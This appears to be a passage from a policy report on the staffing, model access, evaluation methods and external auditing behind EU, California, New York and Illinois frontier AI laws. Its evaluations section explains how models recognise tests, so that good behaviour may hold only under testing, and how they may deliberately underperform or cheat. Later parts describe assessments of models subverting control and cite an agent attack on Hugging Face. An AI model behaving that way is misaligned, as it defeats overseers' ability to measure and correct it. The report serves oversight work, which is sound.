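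There is also pressure to balance the 27 nationalities among staff. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that this was probably an implicit political wish rather than a fixed rule. A vacancy notice from the European Commission (2026) for a post in another department refers to a list of "underrepresented Member States", so the Commission at least tracks the balance. Even a mild preference of this kind could rule out the best candidates for a unit that needs, say, two people who can retrain a large model to bring out its hidden abilities.

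Pay is another obstacle. Transformer found that the salaries advertised in the office's job notices in 2025 ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000 and were lightly taxed. Those are good salaries by European standards, but technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million a year. The Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to negotiate, and some candidates accept other jobs during the several months it takes to recruit them.

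The AI Safety unit in the European Commission's AI Office had no permanent head from the office's launch in June 2024 until December 2025, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*. During that time, the office oversaw the drafting of the Code of Practice, including the rules on elicitation that the unit would have to apply. Delescluse had two decades of experience in digital policy when he was appointed.

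Money and citizenship rules only partly explain the AI Office's staffing, since the Commission could have started earlier or asked for more posts. In November 2025, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan to hire 53 more people, partly to bring more of the Act's enforcement to Brussels. The Commission proposed a lower number in July 2026, although the two plans may not cover exactly the same work.

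### Experts from outside the office

The AI Office can get expertise in several ways without hiring permanent staff. In August 2026, the European Commission announced that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, had become its Lead Scientific Adviser, with a role in model testing and evaluation. Applications for the post had closed in December 2024.

The scientific panel is a larger source of help. Its 60 members serve two-year terms and are experts in fields including frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise on evaluation methods and on which models pose systemic risks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair, according to Uuk.

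The panel is nearly as large as the two enforcement units together, but its members are advisers, and most presumably have other jobs. They could tell the AI Office that a developer should have allowed more attempts at a task, and that may be enough for the Office to open an inquiry. Running the better test takes engineers weeks and requires computing power and access to the model. If the Commission appointed panel members to run the test, enough of them would have to be free at the same time.

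The office can hire contractors for some of this work. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a €9.08 million tender for technical assistance in monitoring compliance and assessing the risks of general-purpose models. The tender has six lots, averaging about €1.5 million each. Contractors can probably build tests faster than the office can recruit people to build them. But officials still have to decide what to order and judge whether the work is good. If only the contractor understands a test, the office will depend on the contractor instead of the developer.

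Cooperation with other governments is a less expensive source of expertise. The EU belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, along with the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. Christoph reports that its members are developing shared approaches to evaluation methods and documentation. This could help the AI Office establish what the state of the art is, since a method that several governments use is easier to defend in court than one the office invented. The network does not give the office access to any developer's model.

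### Access to Anthropic's Mythos

In the spring of 2026, the AI Office had problems with staff and money, and it and its external evaluators also had trouble getting access to some frontier models, according to The Next Web. One was Anthropic's Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. Anthropic gave the model a restricted release in April. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that Anthropic briefed the Commission on the model's cybersecurity abilities and risks. Such a briefing is useful, but the developer chooses what to include.

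Anthropic did offer ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model. ENISA supports the Commission but does not enforce the AI Act. A European body could therefore examine the model only if Anthropic offered it access. In a debate on May 19, the main groups in the European Parliament warned about the EU's dependence on foreign companies for advanced models, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* reported.

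The Commission has been able to compel access to models since its enforcement powers began to apply in August. It has also promised a blueprint for structured access. These changes remove much of the dependence on developers' voluntary cooperation for models on sale in the EU.

A developer that keeps a model off the European market can argue that the EU AI Act does not cover it, although the Commission counts some internal use as placing a model on the market. Other governments can also restrict European officials' access to models. According to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive on June 12, 2026 that blocked access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, for people who were not US citizens. The restriction ended on July 1. While such an order is in force, even a willing American developer may be unable to let a European official test its model.

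To check whether Mythos could do what Anthropic described, the AI Office would have needed not only access but also realistic software to attack, people able to confirm that the vulnerabilities were real, and enough computing power for long runs. The office's strength in cybersecurity would have helped here more than with most other risks.

### California and New York

SB 53 assigns technical filings to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) and lawsuits to the Attorney General. The law does not set staffing levels for this work in either office or require anyone there to have experience evaluating models. OES must also limit access to the confidential summaries of internal-use risk to staff with a specific need to know, which makes it harder to consult other staff who might understand them.

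OES has some relevant experience from coordinating the state's response to disasters, including releases of hazardous materials, and from housing the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which shares information about cyber threats. Its staff should therefore be able to recognise a serious cyberattack and alert the right people. But nothing in OES's usual work would teach them to read a summary of a biological evaluation and notice that the testers made too little effort to elicit the model's capabilities.

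The Attorney General runs a large law office whose lawyers are used to consumer protection and privacy cases against technology companies. They can hire an expert witness once they have a case, but hiring one to look for cases is harder because someone must first suspect that a published test result is misleading. In California, incident reports and whistleblowers may lead them to suspect some breaches.

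New York has given both the filings and the rulemaking to a new office, DIGIT. Its parent, the Department of Financial Services, has had a cybersecurity division since 2019, but DIGIT is starting almost from nothing. Spangler reported its first full-time hire in 2026, the year before the RAISE Act takes effect. Because it is so small, DIGIT will probably spend its first months registering developers and collecting documents. Detailed rules on how to report a test would have to wait until it had someone able to write them.

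The office's funding is more secure than its staffing. Large frontier developers owe fees under the Act, much as banks and insurers already pay the department for their own supervision, so DIGIT can grow while relying less on the state's general budget. But only a few companies are large enough to owe the fees, so each has a strong reason to object to an increase.

New York's Attorney General has also set up an AI unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes. This should make it easier to find cases, because lawyers who work only on AI can learn what a proper evaluation looks like. They would still need technical colleagues or outside experts to challenge an evaluation.

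Neither state can compel access to a model, so neither needs a testing team as large as the AI Office's. One or two people who could read a system card critically would make a large difference to OES or DIGIT. The states face the same competition for such people as the AI Office does, but unlike the AI Office, they can hire people who are not EU citizens.

### Testing bodies without enforcement powers

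The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. Those 90 are more people than the AI Office's two enforcement units had in total a year later, including lawyers. The institute started with £100 million (about $135 million), and Transformer cites a figure of €46.5 million (about $55 million) for the AI Office. The comparison is rough because the AI Office's other units do unrelated work and the institute has no law to enforce.

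The institute was also able to hire faster. It accepts people of nearly all nationalities for many technical posts, can pay more than usual civil service rates, and was free from much of the normal bureaucracy from the start. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025. The EU could copy some of this by paying specialists more, but the citizenship rule applies across the Commission and would be harder to change for one unit.

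In the United States, the equivalent body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. It has agreements with five developers to evaluate their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in 2026. CAISI has had far less money than the British institute. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute.

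After the restricted release of Mythos, the White House considered requiring government review of models before release. CSIS reports that the White House's June 2026 order instead created a voluntary framework, under which participating companies give the federal government early access to their models. CAISI can therefore see some models before the AI Office does, but it cannot fine a developer for poor testing or require better tests.

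California and New York could benefit from CAISI's findings if it published or shared them, but they can hardly rely on it to do so. CAISI is part of an administration that has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A developer that shares a model voluntarily may also do so on condition that the results stay confidential.

The AI Office has a better chance of working with the British institute, through the international network and people who have worked at both. British researchers could explain how they test a model for dangerous abilities in virology, and the AI Office could cite their method as evidence of the state of the art. It would probably need permission from both the institute and the developer to use the institute's test results against that developer. The institute has reason to be careful about giving permission, because it depends on developers' goodwill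 for access to their next models.

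## What current evaluations can and cannot show

With all the staff, computing power and model access it wanted, the AI Office, or DIGIT in New York, could run almost any test that a developer can run, but it would still have to interpret the results. A model may score low because the test was weak, or behave well because it detected that it was being tested. The test may also have become too easy. Even a sound score is poor evidence of how likely anyone is to come to harm.

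### Low scores and weak elicitation

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how much a score depends on when the evaluators stop. They tested six models from 2025 and 2026 on five benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. They gave the models larger budgets than usual, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and on most benchmarks the attempt succeeded if any answer was correct. In half of the attempts, the model learned after each submission how well it had done.

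| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Software | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

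The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points when they were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when they were not. Evaluators therefore have to decide which condition resembles the threat, because a hacker can see at once whether an attack has worked, while a novice growing a virus may wait days to find out.

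The effect is large in cybersecurity. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's ability by the length of task it can complete with 80% reliability, counted in the hours a human expert would need. Raising the leading models' budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14. If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound on its ability.

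A larger token budget does not always raise a model's score. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model whose success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark barely improved with many more tokens. Such a result is useful to a regulator because it suggests that the token budget was not limiting the model, although better tools or further training might still raise the score.

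A developer that reports a single score at a small token budget would therefore struggle to show that its cybersecurity test was state of the art. The AI Office could ask for the whole curve of scores against budget and check whether it had levelled off, which is easier than deciding how many tokens are enough. But some curves do not level off at any affordable budget. AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same amount to the success rate, so three equal improvements require eight times the budget, and someone still has to judge when more testing is not worth the money.

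Whether a model crosses a published threshold can also depend on the token budget used in testing. If a developer's safety framework sets its threshold at an eight-hour hacking task, the same model could fall below it with 2.5 million tokens and above it with 50 million. Unless the framework fixes the budget, the developer could truthfully report either result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades these frameworks, quotes one that promises to match the resources of realistic attackers. The reviewers wanted more detail about those resources.

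### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave differently in the two. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell them apart, using 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The researchers asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether it probably came from a benchmark, and chose the questions that best brought out that model's ability.

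The measure is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing would give a score of 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

These figures show what models can do when asked, but not whether they think about tests unprompted or act on their suspicions. The evidence on that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model changed its behaviour when it recognised a test, but only because researchers had trained it to. It also cites a finding that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. Evaluators can look for such remarks in a model's written reasoning,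 but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an external evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned. The evaluator considered its own tests unreliable because the model's outputs so often mentioned being tested.

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters less for tests of what it can do, because it distorts the results mainly if the model deliberately underperforms or cheats. It matters more for tests of what the model tends to do, because good behaviour may last only as long as the test. Loss of human control, one of the four risks that every signatory of the Code of Practice must assess, is therefore especially hard to test for. A framework might set a threshold of no attempts to evade oversight in 1,000 runs, but a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested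 would pass.

The AI Office could reasonably expect a developer to measure and report how recognisable its tests are, as Li and colleagues recommend, but could hardly penalise it for failing to solve a problem that nobody has solved. The state of the art is a relative standard, so an evaluation can meet it and still deserve little trust. Researchers have had some success in adjusting a model's internal activity so that it behaves in a test as it does with real users. This requires access to the model's internals, which the Commission can demand but the states cannot.

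### Tests that models outgrow

For *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues studied 60 text benchmarks to find out how quickly they saturate. They call a benchmark saturated when the leading models score too close together, near the highest level so far, for anyone to tell them apart reliably. Their index compares the gap between the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅, with the statistical uncertainty in that gap, SE:

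S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Suppose the best model answers 90% of 400 questions correctly and the fifth-best answers 85%. The researchers calculate uncertainty using the square root of the number of questions, here 20, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results. This gives a standard error of about 10 points, so R is about 0.48 and S about 0.79. They class an S of 0.7 or more as high saturation.

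By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 43% of those less than two years old. Larger benchmarks were less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private, too few to show whether it helps.

Tests of dangerous abilities become outdated just as quickly. *ABC-Bench* (2026) introduced a set of biosecurity tasks that major developers use, and leading models already matched or exceeded human experts on them when the paper appeared. In cybersecurity, a new version of Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. The version AISI tested previously had succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder.

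METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, explains that developers could once help rule out biological risk by showing that their models did worse than experts on benchmarks. Models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, so the results no longer rule out the risk, but they do not prove that it exists either.

A legal finding about the state of the art therefore has to refer to a date. The AI Office would have to establish whether a test was still informative when the developer ran it, and published research is slow to show this. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. The typical paper tested models well behind the best ones available at the time. Of the full-text papers on reasoning models, only 21% disclosed whether the model's reasoning mode was on. A regulator that relied on journals would tend to underestimate current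 models and often couldn't tell how researchers had run their tests.

A published threshold tied to a saturated test stops distinguishing between models because every new model exceeds it. The developer can then treat all its models as dangerous or write a harder threshold. The state laws allow a harder threshold if the developer publishes and justifies the change. Readers without expertise will find it hard to tell whether the new threshold is a better measure or a weaker commitment.

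### From a test score to the probability of harm

The most direct way to test whether AI helps novices in a laboratory is to have them do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 participants, most of them undergraduates. The trial randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models had no filters on biological content.

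Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a substantial effect. In a later analysis of data from all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a plausible range of 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6% of the internet group completed them, that range implies a completion rate with AI of about 5% to 16%. AI could therefore have slightly hindered novices or more than doubled their chances.

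Computer-based tests gave very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed even experts on biosecurity-relevant tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, notes that these novices were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A regulator that saw only the computer-based study would probably judge the models far more dangerous than one that saw only the laboratory trial.

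One explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which text cannot easily teach. Another is that the models often gave wrong advice, for instance about which DNA fragments to use. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports this finding from an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models, carried out for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. Models from 2026 are more accurate, so the trial is weak evidence about the models now on sale.

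Trials also take too long for a normal release schedule. Four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial, according to METR, one of whose researchers helped run it. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the faster tests are still reliable.

Developers' own trials can be much more limited. Before releasing its Beam model, the company Reflection compared how well novices could plan the reconstruction of one virus when using Beam and when using a rival model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the trial had a small sample, a significant outlier and no laboratory work. It still concludes that neither model gives novices material help, though a study that small could easily miss a real effect.

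Under the European standard, the AI Office could not reasonably require an eight-week trial before every release, since nobody runs one. It could object if a developer drew a firm conclusion from a question set or a very small trial alone. The published thresholds are harder to apply. OpenAI's "High" level in biology depends on how much a model helps novices, and even a trial with 153 people did not settle that for the models it tested. The probability of an attack also depends on how many people would attempt one and whether they could get the materials, which no test of a model can measure.

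### Acceptable risk and statistical certification

None of the three laws sets a maximum acceptable probability of harm. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl report the same gap in every major regulatory framework they examined and propose a two-stage certificate to fill it.

In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of input variation, ε, within which the system must keep working. Levy and Perl compare δ to the aviation rule that a critical function may fail at most once in a billion hours. Engineers cannot derive δ from tests, because it represents how much risk society is willing to accept.

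In the second stage, a statistical tool estimates how often the system fails:

1. It makes many small random changes to an input, all within ε, and records how confident the system is in its leading wrong answer each time.
2. It checks whether these confidence values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and rescales them if they do not.
3. It uses the curve to calculate the probability that a random change would cause a failure.
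4. It repeats the process for a random sample of inputs, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

The system passes if the resulting upper bound is at most δ. This would suit a regulator with little evaluation capacity, because it could rerun the procedure without access to the model's internals and compare the bound with δ.

The method needs many sampled inputs when δ is very small. It uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the margin of error, which gives a sample size of n = ln(1/α) / (2t²), where t is the margin and α is the accepted chance of being wrong. At 99% confidence, a margin of one percentage point requires about 23,000 inputs. A margin of one in a billion requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take about 73,000 years to test at a million inputs a second. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative, and other statistical methods need fewer samples.

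Its assumptions also fit language models poorly. When researchers added random typing errors to text, the confidence values often failed the check for a normal distribution, which removes the formal guarantee. The estimates were still close to the true values. More seriously, the method assumes that failures happen by chance, but someone trying to misuse a model searches for prompts that cause them. Levy and Perl's worked example is a car's emergency braking camera, where a pedestrian is either there or not. It is much less clear whether a long conversation about cell culture counts as a failure.

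A certificate would also have to apply to an identifiable model. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out that developers often change a hosted model, its instructions or its filters without changing its name. They made 69,600 observations of six OpenAI model names over two months and found that none of the names reliably led to the same configuration. A regulator's finding would face the same problem, so an investigator needs a record of exactly which version the developer tested.

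The first stage could be useful even without the second. If a regulator published an acceptable probability of harm, every developer would at least have to argue that its models met that figure, instead of choosing its own.

### Where evaluations have supported decisions

Most of these problems cast more doubt on reassuring results than on alarming ones. If a model breaks into a simulated network without cheating, it has shown that it can do so, even if the testers failed to draw out its full abilities or the model recognized that it was being tested.

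The clearest case is Mythos, whose release Anthropic restricted amid concern about its hacking abilities. AISI ran its own simulated attacks and also found that Mythos could do things no earlier model had done. The tests covered only some of the abilities that matter in real attacks, as AISI notes, but they were enough to confirm that the concern was serious.

Evaluations have also led developers to treat models differently. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved participants' results by a factor of 2.53 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved them by a factor of 1.70. In May 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological misuse and Sonnet 4 without them. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed the safeguards, though it had not established that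 it did. Two months later, OpenAI postponed the release of a model with downloadable weights to allow more safety tests, since it could not recall the weights once they were public.

Developers and outside testers have also sometimes reached the same reassuring result. In 2024, a RAND trial with 15 teams and an Anthropic trial with 30 experts both found that AI gave no significant help with planning biological or similar attacks. Such agreement is more convincing when the testers use different methods, as these did, than when they share a question set and its flaws.

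The AI Office would have its strongest evidence against a developer if it could make the model do something the developer's evaluation had found it could not do, using a method available at the time of that evaluation. A failed attempt would prove much less. Similarly, one sound demonstration can show that a model has crossed a published threshold, but a low score shows only that these testers did not get the model to cross it with the budget they had.

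## Outside evaluators and auditors

A regulator without its own testers can hire outside experts, as the AI Office does with its contractors, or the law can require developers to use them. These experts may be external evaluators, who test the model, or auditors, who check whether the developer did what a law or its own framework requires.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a virology test with the model's safeguards off. An external evaluator would run its own virology test and report what the model could do. An auditor would look for the logs of the developer's test, confirm which version of the model it used, and ask who approved the result. The evaluator needs virologists, engineers and access to the model, whereas the auditor can do much of the job with documents and interviews. But the auditor may have to report full compliance even if the test was worthless.

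The EU's Code of Practice requires external evaluators, and an Illinois law of July 2026 requires auditors. California and New York require neither.

### The Code's rule on external evaluation

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test a systemic-risk model, in addition to testing it themselves (safety chapter, Appendix 3.5). The evaluators must have relevant expertise and protect the developer's confidential information. The developer must give them adequate access. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), this access can be as deep as what the Code requires for the developer's own evaluation teams.

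The rule has two exceptions. A developer does not need an external evaluator if its model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier reference model, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not appoint one. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. A developer that could not appoint an evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

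The exception for a failed search is reasonable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it could let a developer avoid outside evaluation by offering poor terms. Good evaluators might turn down a week's access with the biology filter on and no right to publish. The AI Office could detect this without expertise in virology by reading the terms of the call for evaluators.

The first draft of the Code gave the AI Office a larger role. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes a commitment to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and lists the AI Office as one possible tester. In the final version, developers have to find the evaluators themselves.

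Industry objected that compulsory outside testing goes beyond the Act, since Article 55 does not mention outsiders and Recital 114 allows internal testing. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chaired one of the Code's drafting groups, replied that companies should not grade their own homework. That is a good reason to have the rule, but it does not answer the legal objection. The objection matters mainly for developers that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, because signatories accepted the rule voluntarily. The Commission could hardly fine Meta just for testing its models in-house, unless outside testing became established enough to count as part of the state of the art.

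### The audit clauses California and New York dropped

California has twice considered requiring annual audits, first in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. A summer 2025 draft of SB 53 included a similar requirement starting in 2030, but lawmakers removed it before passing the bill that September. New York also dropped an audit requirement from the RAISE Act. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), this happened quietly after months of negotiations with "heavy industry influence".

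The remaining duty in both states is for large frontier developers to disclose, in their frameworks and transparency reports, how they use outside evaluators. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. One that did could probably comply with a single sentence naming the evaluator, without saying how long the evaluator had access to the model or whether the model's safeguards were on.

### Annual audits in Illinois

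Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. Most of it follows the California and New York laws, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and its main addition is an annual audit. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large frontier developers need a safety framework and an annual audit only from January 1, 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that date has 90 days before the audit duty begins.

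Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. Three technology industry groups, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. They argued that an audit requirement was premature without certified auditors, auditing methods or agreed safety standards.

The auditor must check compliance with one section of the Act, which covers the framework, transparency reports, summaries of internal-use risk and the ban on misleading statements. The required audit doesn't cover the reporting of critical safety incidents, which is in a separate section, though *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general.

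Including the ban on misleading statements could make the audit more demanding than it first appears. To decide whether a developer's public claim about risk was reasonable, the auditor would need to confirm that the test behind the claim took place and judge its quality.

The auditor's signed report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied";
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improving compliance;
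- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority;
- the audit's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest.

The word "substantially" leaves the auditor some discretion. An auditor might treat one skipped test out of forty as immaterial, even though the Attorney General can seek a penalty whenever a developer fails to follow its own framework.

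The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* summarises this as competence in frontier model safety, but the requirement is looser. An accounting firm that has hired a few specialists could probably qualify. This widens the pool of auditors but also lets in firms whose leaders can't judge their specialists' work.

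Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The Act does not require developers to change auditors after a number of years, and the state neither licenses auditors nor approves the developer's choice. The Act also does not expressly bar a firm from auditing a company where its staff used to work, although the report must disclose conflicts of interest.

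Auditors are entitled to all materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer can require them to read the material on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The Act does not expressly give auditors access to the model itself, so they may have to rely on the developer's records of how the model behaved.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the Act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests, which suggests that lawmakers expected officials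 to obtain some, perhaps by subpoena.

A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Illinois may let developers comply with an equivalent federal regime instead, but only if that regime also requires independent audits. The federal audits would have to cover incident reporting, which the state's own audits do not.

### Evaluators inside the companies

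In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Until then, outsiders had often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught incidents like the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models work covertly against their developers, adds that the risk depends on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo stood to gain work from such arrangements, but its argument is sound, because a test of a finished model cannot show what an earlier version did inside the company.

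On October 15, Anthropic announced an arrangement under which a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, sees its safety evidence and publishes conclusions about the risks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish all the evidence itself because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

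METR released its first publications under high access on November 5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

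The other publication, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows what an outsider can add. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR reached this view using a private version of the risk report and extensive unpublished data. A state official with only the public version would have had much less information.

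OpenAI set out its programme, which has four assessors, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and OpenAI's statements, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control during training, testing and internal use | Six people for four months; two public reports |
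| Goodfire | What happens inside a model as it trains | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will also publish findings |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then a test of its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |

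These terms allow less access than an employee has, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the two are not comparable. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, gets a handful of models, including at least one available only inside OpenAI, and a selection of internal tests. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it and also approves the staff Transluce sends.

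Apollo's contact with employees is limited too. It must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone who is not on a pre-approved list. It cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and said that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

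OpenAI's publication rules also differ from Anthropic's. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the ones outsiders know least about. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both assessors may tell readers how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as an essential part of the agreement. The right is valuable because readers can give a conclusion less weight if they know the evaluator could not see the training data.

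Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The announced terms do not entitle a regulator to receive them. The four pilots also do not test for biological or cyber risks, so they could at most help OpenAI meet the Code's rule on external evaluators for the risk of loss of control.

The arrangements are voluntary, but state law could make them partly binding. If a developer committed to embedded evaluators in its safety framework, SB 53 would require it to keep them until it changed the framework. The ban on misleading statements might also apply to a developer that publicly claimed to give evaluators much deeper access than it did.

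### Too few evaluators, and who pays them

Laws that call for outside evaluation depend on the expertise that already exists. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and SecureBio has tested models for both. If Illinois, the AI Office and every large developer wanted the same specialists, many would have to wait or settle for less experienced ones. Evaluators that work for developers may also have trouble qualifying as independent experts for the Commission.

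*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The article cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors work for a government and the bank cannot remove them.

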